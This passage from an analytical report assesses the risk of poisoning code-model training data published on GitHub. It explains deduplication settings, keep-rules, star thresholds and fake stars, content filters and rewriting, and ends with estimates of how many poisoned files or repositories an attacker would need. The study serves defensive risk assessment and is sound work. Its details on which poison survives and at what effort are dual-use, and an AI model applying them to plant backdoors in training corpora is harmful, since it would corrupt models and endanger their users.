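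There is little public evidence on whether the largest developers refresh their data more often, as might be expected. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish when they collected their training data and whether collection is continuing, as ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* sets out. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary. From a notice that collection is continuing, an outsider would learn that new code can enter the training data, but not which repositories the crawler visits or how often.

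A repository that stays public for two or three years is likely to be online for at least one large crawl, so a risk assessor can't assume that an attacker will miss it. Whether the files then reach a model depends mostly on the builder's deduplication and filters. An attack that must be timed to a particular week will probably fail, at least with a snapshot corpus.

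## What deduplication removes

Public code contains many copies. BigCode counted 51.76 billion files in the repositories it downloaded for The Stack v1, but only 5.28 billion distinct ones. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenCoder* that nearly 75% of the files they collected were exact duplicates, which they attributed to forking and copy-pasting.

Corpus builders remove copies because repeated text wastes computing power and makes a model more likely to reproduce its training data verbatim. BigCode also found that removing near-copies improved its test models in every experiment. Deduplication makes publishing the same file hundreds of times nearly useless to an attacker, although it wasn't meant as a defense against poisoning. It does much less against an attacker who writes hundreds of different files.

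### Identical files

Exact deduplication relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing even one character almost certainly produces a different one. The dataset's builder can therefore keep one file per hash without comparing the files. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face computed hashes with SHA-1, a standard function, and stored each distinct file once, however many repositories contained it.

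*SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the deduplication methods used for seven early code models. Five of those models had only exact matches removed from their training data, so two copies that differed by a single word would both have stayed in.

### Nearly identical files

Near-deduplication measures how much text two files share. *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* (2023), a guide to BigCode's method, describes a program that splits each file into words at every character that isn't a letter or digit, so punctuation and spacing don't count. The program then lists every run of five consecutive words (the first to the fifth, the second to the sixth, and so on). Papers call these words tokens, but they differ from the tokens a language model processes.

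If *A* and *B* are the sets of five-word pieces from two files, their Jaccard similarity is

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The similarity of two files is the number of pieces found in both divided by the number found in at least one. It ranges from 0 for files with no pieces in common to 1 for files with all the same pieces. For example, a file of 200 words has 196 pieces, if none repeats. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them, so the two versions share 191 pieces out of 201, a similarity of 0.95. The Stack v2 and v3 use 0.7 as the cutoff for a near-duplicate.

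Comparing every pair among billions of files would take far too long, so the program gives each file a short signature, using a method called MinHash. A hash function turns each piece of the file into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number. Repeating this with 256 different hash functions gives a signature of 256 numbers.

Similar files get similar signatures. For any one function, the smallest number across two files comes from a piece that is effectively chosen at random from all the pieces in either file. The files get the same number only if both contain that piece, and the chance of that is their Jaccard similarity. Two files with a similarity of 0.95 should therefore agree on about 243 of the 256 numbers.

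The next step, locality-sensitive hashing, finds pairs with similar signatures without comparing them all. The program cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and treats two files as a candidate pair if at least one band matches completely. For files with similarity *s*, a given band matches with probability *s*^*r*, so the chance that they become a candidate pair is

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

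ModelScope's *Source code for data_juicer.ops.deduplicator.document_minhash_deduplicator*, which adapts BigCode's script, sets *b* and *r* by trying every combination and balancing false matches against missed ones. For 256 numbers and a cutoff of 0.7, this gives 25 bands of ten numbers, leaving six unused. At a similarity of 0.8, a given band matches with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.107. The chance that at least one of the 25 matches is 1 − 0.893^25, or about 94%.

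Huang and colleagues used a longer signature, with 16 bands of 128 numbers. The table compares the two settings.

| Jaccard similarity | BigCode: 25 bands of 10 | OpenCoder: 16 bands of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4% | Practically 0% |
| 0.7 | 51% | Practically 0% |
| 0.8 | 94% | Practically 0% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.9% | 0.002% |
| 0.95 | Over 99.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.99 | Over 99.9% | 99.4% |

Both developers say they remove near-duplicates, but OpenCoder's settings catch little besides almost identical files. That may be one reason the step removed only another 6% of its files. A risk assessor therefore needs to know a pipeline's settings as well as whether it removes near-duplicates.

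These percentages are for an ideal case. Ben Allal and colleagues tested several settings on 200,000 Python files and adopted five-word pieces with a cutoff of 0.7. With these settings, the method missed 24% of duplicates among files with a similarity above 0.85, although the formula predicts less than 1%. It had missed 35% with BigCode's earlier settings.

Finally, the program links the matching pairs into groups and keeps one file from each group. If file A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into the same group, even if A and C have much less in common. A large batch of similar files is therefore likely to end up in one group even when the program misses some of the matching pairs.

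Early versions of BigCode's pipeline checked the similarity of the files in each group. BigCode later dropped this check because its models did best when it treated every candidate pair as duplicates. For v3, Hugging Face again checks the estimated similarity of each candidate pair.

Any team that can afford to train a large code model can afford to deduplicate its training data. *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* reports that BigCode can deduplicate 1.4 terabytes of data in under four hours on rented computers that cost $15 an hour.

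### What happens to 250 poisoned files

If an attacker publishes 250 poisoned files, each in a separate repository, and a crawler collects them all, the number left after deduplication depends on how similar the files are.

| Published files | After exact deduplication | After near-deduplication by file |
|---|---|---|
| One file repeated 250 times | 1 | 1 |
| 250 slightly different copies of one file | 250 | About 1 |
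| Ten files, each in 25 slightly different copies | 250 | About 10 |
| 250 files with little text in common | 250 | 250 |

In the first row, each published file has at most a 1 in 250 (0.4%) chance of inclusion, even before any quality filter. More copies wouldn't help, since even a million would be reduced to one file. The attacker's effort therefore depends much more on the number of sufficiently different files than on the number of accounts or repositories.

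The table also assumes that the poisoned files resemble only one another. If they are altered copies of someone else's file, deduplication may group them with the original and could then remove every poisoned copy.

A model may train on a surviving file more than once. Lozhkov and colleagues allowed up to five passes over The Stack v2 when they trained StarCoder2, so the model could have trained on one surviving file up to five times, far fewer than 250.

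Deduplication changes what the poison counts mean in several experiments on code models. Near-deduplication would probably have cut Aghakhani and colleagues' 160 files to about ten and Yan and colleagues' 140 payload files to about 20, because both teams made their poison by copying a few base files. For an outside attacker, 160 is better understood as a number of exposures during training than as the number of files to publish.

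Schuster and colleagues' poison might have fared even worse under deduplication, because the unaltered originals were in the same corpus. But most of the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor would probably have survived, because they consisted partly of random tokens.

### Repetition within different files

Near-deduplication compares whole files, so the same few lines can appear in many files without making them near-duplicates. Chopra deduplicated current snapshots of 306 repositories and found that, in the median repository, 4.5% of the source code still lay inside passages of at least 128 bytes that also appeared in another file in the same repository.

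A poisoned payload can be as short as a single function call. If 250 otherwise unrelated programs all contain the same insecure call, they don't count as duplicates, and the model can still learn from it. Removing passages that repeat across files would catch more of this, but *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode* leaves open whether that would be good for code, where ordinary programs legitimately share many lines.

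Deduplication also doesn't check what a file does. It keeps one file from every group, so a group of malicious files leaves one malicious file in the corpus. A clean file and a copy with one malicious line may have a similarity close to 1. If they are in the same group, the keep rule alone determines which one stays.

### Which copy stays

Among duplicates, The Stack v3 keeps the file from the repository with the most stars. Ties go to the repository with more forks, then the one with a permissive license, and then the one created earliest.

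If a stranger copies a well-known file and changes a few lines, this rule usually keeps the clean original and removes the altered copy, because the original project normally has more stars. It would have removed many of Schuster and colleagues' poisoned files if they had come from new repositories, since the originals came from some of the most-starred projects on GitHub.

But stars belong to repositories, not individual files. A popular project may contain an old copy of a library whose own repository has fewer stars. If the old copy has a known flaw and is similar enough to the fixed version to count as a duplicate, the rule keeps the flawed file and drops the fixed one. Likewise, if an attacker took over a popular project, the rule would keep the attacker's files over similar ones from repositories with fewer stars.

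The rule also depends on star counts, which people can inflate by buying stars from accounts with no real interest in a project. A poisoned copy with enough fake stars could be the one kept from its group, which would put the poison into the corpus and remove the clean version. Fork counts have a similar weakness, and any owner can add a permissive license. The creation date is harder to fake, but an attacker may already control an old repository.

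Ties are probably common, because more than 40% of files in the Python, Java and JavaScript data that Ben Allal and colleagues used came from repositories with no stars. If none of the repositories in a group has stars, forks or a license, deduplication keeps the file from the oldest one, which usually favors the original over a recent copy.

For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues instead broke ties by preferring files from repositories with more stars and forks, and then the file with the latest commit. Chopra examined the released program and found that it ranks repositories by license before stars. Huang and colleagues kept the file with the most stars and the latest commit. Preferring recent commits gives users more current code, but it can favor a newly altered copy over an untouched original with the same number of stars.

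Some widely used tools keep whichever file in a duplicate group comes first in the input, without ranking the files. These include the script that BigCode released for use on a single computer and ModelScope's adaptation of it. Whether a clean file or its poisoned copy survives then depends on the input order. If that order were random, an original with ten poisoned copies would have only a 1 in 11 chance of being kept, so an attacker could improve the odds by publishing many copies.

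### Malicious changes in a repository's history

If a corpus includes old versions of files, the rule for which duplicate to keep also affects whether a malicious change can survive after maintainers revert it. Chopra tested the BigCode script on complete repository histories. The sample covered eight programming languages and included only projects with at least ten stars and 200 commits, so it represents active projects rather than the many tiny ones.

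The history of a typical repository held 19 times as much text as its current code (95% confidence interval 17 to 23). For 25 large, mature repositories, the median was 89 times. Exact deduplication removed essentially none of this text, because each saved version differs at least slightly from the others. Near-deduplication at a cutoff of 0.7 reduced the total to about twice the size of the current code. Stricter cutoffs left more text. At 0.9, the total was between 4.4 and 5.8 times the size of the current code.

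The version that survived was often out of date. The script kept the current version of 52% of files in the random sample and 40% in the ten mature repositories that Chopra could test, because it keeps the first version in its input and Chopra had sorted the versions by hash, which is unrelated to their age. When Chopra kept the newest version in each group instead, 94% of current versions survived in both sets, and the extra text was only 0.1 to 0.2 times the size of the current code.

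Chopra didn't trace malicious changes, but the effect of each rule is fairly easy to work out. Suppose a group contains 30 similar versions of a file, and three of them include malicious code that maintainers later removed. If deduplication keeps one version effectively at random, there is a 3 in 30 (10%) chance that the corpus will include a malicious one. Keeping the newest version reduces that chance to zero, because the newest version is clean.

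Keeping only the newest version of a file does not remove malicious code that nobody has noticed, because the newest version still contains it. A malicious change that rewrites much of a file may also make the altered version too different to be grouped with the others. Deduplication would then keep one malicious version even after the maintainers restored the old code.

Without deduplication across versions, a single accepted change can produce many copies of the poison. Chopra measured how often genuine bug fixes recur in the 12 Python projects behind SWE-bench, a test of how well models fix real software problems. On the main branch, the lines that a fix added appeared in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed. Malicious code that goes unnoticed could persist in the same way. A corpus that stores every version might then contain more than a dozen copies of one successful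 contribution, and storing each change as a before-and-after pair would add more.

Chopra knows of no published history dataset that runs near-deduplication across the versions of a file. Some history datasets remove repeated commits, but they keep later versions of a file because each comes from a different commit. This doesn't affect snapshot corpora such as The Stack v3.

### What each pipeline compares

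The example of 250 repositories also depends on whether the builder compares individual files or whole repositories.

| Pipeline | What near-deduplication compares | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack v2 | Files within each programming language | File with most stars and forks, then latest commit |
| The Stack v3 | Files in all languages together | File with most stars, then most forks, a permissive license and earliest repository |
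| OpenCoder | Individual files | File with most stars and latest commit |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Whole repositories | One repository from each group |
| BigCode's local script | Whatever files the user supplies | First file in the input |

Deduplicating whole repositories keeps each project complete, which helps a model learn how files work together. But if 250 otherwise different projects contain the same poisoned file, no project is a near-duplicate of another, so all 250 copies can stay unless a separate step removes identical files. Deduplicating individual files would leave only one copy. Huang and colleagues found that deduplicating by file also produced better models.

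The difference between v2 and v3 probably matters less for poisoning. Copies of a program are usually in the same language, so comparing files within each language would normally catch them. Comparing files across all languages also catches copies that the software has labeled as different languages.

Deduplication can cover only part of the training data. Lozhkov and colleagues deduplicated code, pull requests, notebooks, issues and documentation, but not the ready-made text collections they added, such as Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. A developer who combines several corpora may also reintroduce duplicates, even if each corpus has already been deduplicated.

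*Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a bug in this step also made The Stack v2 discard more files than its builders intended. Hugging Face discovered the bug while building v3, which corrects it. The article doesn't give the number of files lost, so it's hard to estimate how much the bug lowered an outsider's chances of poisoning the dataset. Some poisoned files may have been among those lost, but the bug was not a reliable defense.

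Near-deduplication removed about 13% of v3, compared with more than half of v1 and v2. According to Hugging Face, it reduced v1 from 6.4 to 2.9 terabytes, v2 from 67.5 to 32.1, and v3 from 113.7 to 99.3. The corrected bug, the new check on candidate pairs and the exclusion of most forks may all have contributed to the smaller reduction in v3.

These figures measure size rather than the number of files, so they don't give the chance that a particular file survives. They show that most of v3's reduction to 15.9 terabytes came after near-deduplication. An attacker who publishes copies would still lose almost all of them, but this step is unlikely to remove a poisoned file that resembles nothing else in the crawl.

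## Star thresholds and quality filters

After deduplication, the corpus builder may still reject a poisoned file because its repository seems too obscure or the file seems like poor training material. Builders mostly designed these filters to improve the model or avoid legal trouble. The filters stop some poison by accident, but are least likely to stop a poisoned file that looks like ordinary source code.

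### Minimum star counts

In 2022, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released PolyCoder, a code model trained only on repositories with at least 50 stars. More recent pretraining corpora have lower thresholds. The new crawl described in *daVinci-LLM* requires at least ten stars, and The Stack v3 sets a minimum only for forks.

Builders are often stricter about the data they use to train coding agents on real software tasks than about pretraining data. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes a collection of such tasks in less common programming languages, drawn only from merged pull requests in repositories with at least ten stars, a permissive license and some activity since the start of 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also excludes repositories with few stars from this kind of data, but doesn't give a threshold. An unknown repository may therefore enter a pretraining corpus but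 have little chance of supplying data for the agent training that follows.

### Why many builders avoid star thresholds

A star threshold discards a lot of useful code. Ben Allal and colleagues tested one while developing SantaCoder in 2022. They started with 268 GB of deduplicated and filtered Python, Java and JavaScript from The Stack v1. They trained one model with 1.1 billion parameters on all of it and another on only the files from repositories with at least five stars, each for 118 billion tokens.

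The threshold removed more than 60% of the data, and raising it to ten stars would have removed another 5%. The table also shows the share of missing lines of code that each model reproduced exactly.

| Language | All data | Five or more stars | Score with all data | Score with five or more stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 75.6 GB | 26.6 GB | 42% | 37% |
| Java | 110 GB | 35.8 GB | 64% | 54% |
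| JavaScript | 82.7 GB | 20.8 GB | 61% | 57% |

The filtered model also did worse at writing whole functions. On two sets of programming problems, the share it solved at least once in 100 tries was 3 to 6 percentage points lower in all three languages.

Some of this loss could come from repetition, because the filtered model had less than a third as much data and must have trained on each file about three times as often. But Ben Allal and colleagues found that it fell behind early in training, before repetition should have mattered much, and concluded that filtering had reduced the quality of the data as well as the quantity.

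Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison for OpenCoder with two models of 1.5 billion parameters, again using a threshold of five stars. The model trained on all the data did better on programming tests, although the paper shows the scores only as a graph. The model trained on the filtered data had the lower training loss, meaning it predicted its own training data more accurately. Huang and colleagues suspect that code from starred repositories is cleaner but less varied, and that the loss of variety outweighed the gain in quality.

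Both experiments used small models, and neither tested whether popular repositories contain safer code. Still, their results agree and give developers who want the best model a good reason to include repositories with no stars.

### How much protection a threshold buys

A star threshold stops the easiest form of the attack, in which the attacker publishes code from a new account and does nothing to attract attention.

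A star threshold filters repositories rather than the individual files a model learns from. Once a repository has enough stars, all of its files are eligible, and a single repository can contain hundreds of different files. Raising the minimum from zero to ten stars therefore doesn't require an attacker to earn ten stars for every poisoned file.

Stars are also easy to fake. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, built a tool called StarScout to find fake stars in GH Archive, which recorded 326 million stars between July 2019 and December 2024. The tool looks for two patterns:

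- An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
- A group of at least 50 accounts repeatedly stars the same repositories together. The group must cover at least ten repositories, each of which gets stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

Either pattern can flag innocent projects, because fake accounts also star well-known repositories to look normal. He and colleagues therefore counted a repository as having a fake star campaign only if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 fake stars and these made up over half of that month's total. Fake stars also had to exceed 10% of all the stars it had ever received.

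StarScout found about 6.0 million suspected fake stars. The stricter test left 18,617 repositories with campaigns and about 301,000 participating accounts. Campaigns surged in 2024, and 16.66% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars in July of that year had campaigns.

He et al. had no list of genuine and fake stars to check these results against, so they used two indirect tests. StarScout found 81% of the 847 repositories in a known malware operation that used suspicious stars. By January 2025, 90.4% of the repositories with campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5.0% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Some of the 18,617 repositories may have been flagged wrongly, but most probably weren't.

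Many of these repositories seem to have been bait for malware. The deleted ones often had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. About 84% of all the repositories with campaigns had less than ten days between their first and last recorded activity.

Repositories like these are a fairly small threat to a snapshot corpus. Assuming the 81-day crawl from the earlier illustration, a repository that GitHub removed after ten days would have had about a 12% chance of being online when the crawler came. Many of those that He and colleagues reported to GitHub offered a download in a compressed or executable file, and The Stack v3 leaves out binary files. A poisoner could be harder to notice than a malware distributor because the attack doesn't require anyone to download or run anything. The high deletion rate is therefore weak evidence of how quickly GitHub would find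 a repository of poisoned source code.

Fake stars did little to attract real ones. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars in one month was associated with about 0.07% more new real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. This association was about a fifth as strong as that for real stars, and it later turned slightly negative. He et al. warn that these correlations may not be causal. Fake stars can still help a repository pass a corpus builder's star threshold, because the threshold depends on the number displayed when the crawler visits, whether or not real users have taken an interest.

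GitHub's moderation may make star thresholds more effective. He et al. found several malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but were still online. A star threshold would keep these repositories out of a later crawl that could otherwise include them.

It is hard to say how often people use fake stars to pass a threshold of five or ten stars. StarScout excludes repositories with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, because sellers often have a minimum order of about that size. The study's data also end with 2024, so they don't cover the period after the surge, although He and colleagues presented the study at a conference in April 2026.

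A star threshold also doesn't help when an attacker takes over a popular repository. It mainly hinders careless or very low-budget attacks, and it excludes a substantial amount of training data.

### Rules about the contents of a file

The Stack v3 relies more on rules about individual files. Hugging Face took most of these rules from the earlier StarCoder2 pipeline. They are simple enough to run on billions of files, and most are meant to remove data, machine output and text with little programming in it.

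| A file fails if | What the rule mainly removes |
|---|---|
| Letters make up less than 25% of its characters (letters and digits for assembly code) | Number tables and other raw data |
| Its lines average over 100 characters, or any line exceeds 1,000, except in some data and text formats | Compressed scripts and data stored as code |
| It has more than 100,000 lines, with a limit of 512 for several data and configuration formats | Very large data files |
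| It contains huge blocks of encoded data | Images and other files stored as text |
| Its first five lines contain a notice that a program generated it | Machine-written code |
| It is a web page with fewer than 100 visible characters, or with visible text making up less than 20% of the file | Pages that are nearly all markup |

None of these rules checks whether the code is safe. They might catch a crude attack that fills a file with random symbols, but an otherwise normal program with one insecure line would pass. Hugging Face does not report testing the rules on poisoned code.

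Real insecure code offers some indirect evidence. Jahanshahi and Mockus found thousands of files with since-fixed vulnerabilities in the smaller training version of The Stack v2, and those files had passed much the same rules. It is unknown how many other vulnerable files the rules removed, so this doesn't give a pass rate, but vulnerable code does get through in large numbers.

Filtering and related steps removed 84% of what remained of The Stack v3 after near-deduplication, but that figure is a misleading measure of how strict the rules are. Much of the removed data may have been in a small number of very large files. Hugging Face also limits the total amount of XML, HTML, JSON and JavaScript, so a JavaScript file may be left out even if nothing is wrong with it.

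A count of files is more useful for estimating the odds that a single file passes the filters. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built a new corpus from GitHub repositories downloaded up to October 2025. About 7.8 billion files passed the first checks, which included a minimum share of letters and limits on encoded data. Further cleaning kept 7.1 billion of these, or 91%. It used rules like those of The Stack v3 for long lines and generated code, and added others, such as a minimum share of programming keywords. Only about 137 million of the files removed were dropped because they contained notices marking them as generated code.

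The 91% doesn't count what the first checks removed, so it isn't the full pass rate. But those checks also targeted unusable or badly encoded text, non-code directories and oversized data. An ordinary source file in a common language probably has a better than even chance of passing rules like these, and perhaps a much better one.

Tu and colleagues also filter near-duplicates less strictly than The Stack v3 does. They keep about half the files in each group of near-duplicates, so 125 of 250 slightly altered copies of one file could remain, instead of about one.

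OpenCoder's rules are more detailed, and Huang and colleagues used over 130, some specific to one language. For example, they counted how often Python files contain the statement "pass", which does nothing, and how often C files use "goto", which jumps to another part of the program. They wanted to remove files with little logic, files that make no sense without the rest of their project, and files with very irregular formatting. They set the limits to remove as much data harmful to training as possible without changing the overall mix of code. A neatly written program with a security flaw could pass every rule of this kind.

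### Personal data and licenses

Redaction done for privacy can also affect poisoned code. The Stack v3's pipeline replaces email addresses, passwords, access keys, names and IP addresses with placeholders. If a payload makes a computer contact an attacker's IP address, this step may remove the address before any model is trained on the code.

Detection of personal data is imperfect. Ben Allal and colleagues tested an older BigCode tool on 400 hand-labeled files. It found over 90% of the email addresses and over 80% of the IP addresses, but only slightly more than half of the secret keys. The Stack v3 uses a newer detector, so these figures are only a rough guide. Replacing personal data also does not remove a payload such as a weak encryption mode.

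According to Hugging Face, both versions of The Stack v3 include only files with a permissive license or no detected license. To detect licenses, the pipeline uses a program called ScanCode to check files with names such as LICENSE or README, then applies any license it finds to everything in that directory and its subdirectories.

A license filter barely hinders someone who publishes poison from their own repository, because owners choose their own licenses. It can keep out poison that an attacker gets into somebody else's project. Many popular projects use licenses that aren't permissive, such as the GNU General Public License, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. The Stack v3 should exclude code under such a license, however many stars the project has. When estimating the danger from a compromised repository, it therefore makes sense to check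 its license before its popularity.

### Malware scans

Some dataset builders look for malicious files. Lozhkov and colleagues scanned for malware when they prepared the training data for StarCoder2. BigCode had already removed some files it had flagged as malicious in version 1.2 of The Stack, though it warned in the changelog that the removal was "not exhaustive".

A malware scan helps catch copies of known malicious programs. It might also catch a payload like the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which downloads and runs a program, if the command resembles known malicious code. But a program that uses ECB isn't malware. It does what its author says, only insecurely, and many honest programmers have written similar code.

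Tools that look for security flaws in source code would be better suited to catching that kind of poison, but attackers can design it to evade them too, as Yan and colleagues did with CodeBreaker.

The cleaning steps that Hugging Face lists for The Stack v3 closely follow those for The Stack v2 but don't include its malware scan, and Hugging Face warns that the newer corpus may contain malicious code. A risk assessor therefore shouldn't assume that v3 was scanned for malware.

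### Learned quality scores

Fixed rules can't measure how clear or well organized a program is, so some model developers train a model to do it. They have a large language model grade a sample of files, then train a smaller model to predict those grades. The smaller model scores the rest of the corpus, because grading every file with the large model would be too expensive. ByteDance used this approach for Seed-Coder and dropped roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of files.

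At that cutoff, a poisoned file of average quality would get through. Tu and colleagues reused Seed-Coder's grading instructions and describe them as a measure of how well code is presented. Well-presented code isn't necessarily secure, since a file with clear names and helpful comments can still use a weak cipher.

The score also covers the whole file, so if an attacker changes one line in a 200-line program, the other 199 lines still determine most of the score. This is an inference from how the scores work, since Tu and colleagues did not test their scorer on insecure or poisoned files. They judged their filters by how well the resulting models solved programming problems.

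UltraData-Code shows that learned filters can be much more selective than Seed-Coder's. Tu and colleagues first cleaned and deduplicated their files to make a broad corpus, then used three small models to pick out a narrower set in 11 programming languages:

- One model sorts files by their main purpose, such as implementing an algorithm, serving a website or testing other code, and rejects unsuitable files such as generated or empty ones.
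- Another estimates how much problem-solving logic a file contains.
- The last predicts the quality grade.

A file has to satisfy all three. About 12.2% of the files in those languages did, leaving some 400 billion tokens.

The quality grade contributed little to this reduction because 92.3% of files in the Python data were already above the minimum. The other two models did nearly all of the filtering. To measure how much each part helped, Tu and colleagues further trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of Python. The scores are the average share of problems the model solved on its first try, across four sets of Python problems.

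| Python training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cleaned and deduplicated, with no further selection | 25.2% |
| Selected by quality grade only | 24.0% |
| Selected by problem-solving logic only | 37.1% |
| Selected by all three models | 43.1% |

Selecting code by quality alone was no better than not selecting at all. Developers therefore have a reason to filter for a particular kind of code, and such filters may block poisoned code more effectively than quality scores do.

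If poisoned files passed at the average rate, about 31 out of 250 would remain. The real number could be very different, because a file's chance of passing depends on what it does. Files that mainly implement algorithms made up only 3.7% of the cleaned Python data, and the selection was designed to favor them. Code that handles web requests, where cross-site scripting and path traversal usually occur, probably has a below-average chance of passing. But the filter accepts files of any useful type if they contain enough logic, and the attacker decides what the rest of the program does.

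The selected set is also smaller, and Tu and colleagues intend it for further training after the main pretraining run. Any poison that passed the filter would make up a larger share of the data and reach the model later, when it may have more effect. The filter protects only this later stage, because a file it rejects can remain in the broad corpus, which a developer could use for the main run.

### A test on planted poison

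Graf and colleagues tested filters on actual poison, though in web pages rather than code. They replaced existing comments with short questions and answers containing false or biased claims, then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, the training corpus for the latest OLMo models. Of these pages, 28.8% passed basic rules on features such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a learned quality filter, which gives the overall pass rate of 5.5% mentioned earlier.

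The filters removed most of the poisoned pages because they remove most pages, whether poisoned or not. With their original comments, only 7.2% of the pages passed, and Graf and colleagues judged that the poison made no significant difference.

Graf and colleagues also considered an attacker who checks drafts against public filtering tools. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise poisoned comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier ones had survived. The revisions did not significantly improve survival. This may be because a comment is a small part of a page, and the rest of the page largely determines the result. On GitHub, the attacker writes the whole file, so the finding is less reassuring for code. Tu and colleagues have published their classifiers, so an outsider could check how a file would score.

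### Rewriting text before training

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite their raw data before training on it. They do this mainly to make messy text clearer, but rewriting also changes the exact wording that some attacks depend on.

Graf and colleagues measured this with web pages that had passed the filters. They planted material from the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues had studied, using 257 to 310 pages for each. They then split the pages into passages of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

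| Planted material | Pages that still contained it after rewriting |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| A harmful answer | 70.0% |
| The trigger that went with the harmful answer | 6.7% |
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by an exact repetition of the question | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the unnatural strings but kept about two-thirds of the claims, because a good paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. Most of the harmful answers also survived, but at most 6.7% of the pages still had the trigger meant to elicit them, so rewriting can break a backdoor without removing everything objectionable.

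Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor would therefore do very badly in a corpus rewritten this way. Hu and colleagues' declarations might do better, because a paraphrase could easily keep a natural trigger and its stated link to a command, although it might change the exact command. Graf and colleagues did not test this kind of poison.

The effect of rewriting is harder to predict for source code. A model that tidies up a program might replace a weak encryption mode with a safer one, or it might treat the mode as part of the program's intended behavior and keep it. Instructions to fix security problems would presumably make the replacement more likely, while instructions to preserve the program's behavior could make it less likely.

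Tu and colleagues go further than tidying up code. They give a model files that implement algorithms and have it invent an exercise inspired by each one, with a solution and tests. Little of the original wording is likely to remain, and a payload unrelated to the algorithm would probably disappear. But they use this method only on a narrow selection of files and mix the results with human-written code, so poison in that code could still reach the model being trained.

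## Estimating how many repositories an attacker would need

The 0.13% inclusion probability for poisoned web comments comes from a method that Graf and colleagues call HalfLife. The same calculation works for repositories, but nobody has measured all its inputs.

### The HalfLife estimate for web comments

HalfLife divides the route into a training corpus into three stages and multiplies their probabilities:

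P(included) = P(placed) × P(captured, if placed) × P(not filtered, if captured)

Placement requires a page where an attacker can add text, and capture requires the text to survive both the crawl and the conversion to plain text. For comments, the calculation is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting.

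Much of this was simulated. Graf and colleagues got the first figure by looking for comment sections in 181,857 stored Common Crawl pages. For the other two, they edited poison into stored pages and posted comments only on their own test sites. The 0.13% therefore doesn't account for the chance that a real site would block or delete the comment, or that the next crawl would skip the page.

The figure of 190,000 also overstates the work in one respect, because about 97% of those pages have no comment section and an attacker who can recognize a comment section would skip them. On pages with one, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so some 6,300 comments would be enough. Finding places to post them could be harder than estimated, though. In a separate count of comment systems, only about 23% of the pages accepted comments from people without an account. An attacker limited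 to such pages would have to search about 820,000 pages to place the same 6,300 comments.

### Adapting the method to repositories

People who own a repository can add any file they like, so the first probability is 1 for an attacker who uses their own. The later stages need different figures. If *n* is the number of poisoned files that the training run must contain, then

files to publish = *n* / (*c* × *u* × *f* × *s*)

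where

- *c* is the share of the files that a crawler collects,
- *u* is the share of those that remain after deduplication,
- *f* is the share of those that pass the filters, and
- *s* is the share of the finished corpus that the developer uses in the run.

Dividing the result by the number of useful poisoned files in each repository gives the number of repositories.

HalfLife has no equivalent of *s* because it only covers the process up to the finished corpus. A developer may train on only part of a corpus, or may go through it several times, which makes *s* greater than 1. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, the StarCoder2 models trained on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens, using a training set of just over 900 billion unique tokens.

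### A base case

This estimate is only an illustration. About 77% of the repositories that Hugging Face collected for The Stack v3 have at least one file in the training version. Suppose the crawler finds all the poisoned repositories online, no two poisoned files are alike, and 77% of the files reach the finished corpus. If a model trains on the whole corpus once, an attacker would need to publish about 325 files (250 / 0.77) to get 250 into the training run.

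If the developer instead picks 500 billion of the 4.9 trillion tokens at random, each file in the corpus has about a 10% chance of being used, so the attacker has to publish about 3,200 files.

The table repeats the calculation for two larger requirements. The last column assumes ten useful poisoned files per repository.

| Poison needed in the run | Tokens used | Files to publish | Repositories, at ten files each |
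|---|---|---|---|
| 250 files | 4.9 trillion | About 325 | About 33 |
| 250 files | 500 billion | About 3,200 | About 320 |
| 2,500 files | 4.9 trillion | About 3,200 | About 320 |
| 2,500 files | 500 billion | About 32,000 | About 3,200 |
| 0.1% of code tokens | 4.9 trillion | About 3.8 million | About 380,000 |
| 0.1% of code tokens | 500 billion | About 3.8 million | About 380,000 |

The last two rows assume files of 1,680 tokens, the average in Souly and colleagues' experiments. They are the same because a training run a tenth of the size needs a tenth as much poison. The share of code in the training data does matter here. If code makes up a fifth of the data and the attack needs to poison 0.1% of all tokens, the poison has to be 0.5% of the code, which takes about 19 million published files.

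Ten files per repository isn't many, since the full version of The Stack v3 has contents for about 15.6 billion of the files that Hugging Face lists, an average of 70 per repository. But if a developer joins each repository's files into one long training document, ten poisoned files might count as one document. The attacker in the first row would then need up to 325 repositories instead of 33.

### Which assumption matters most

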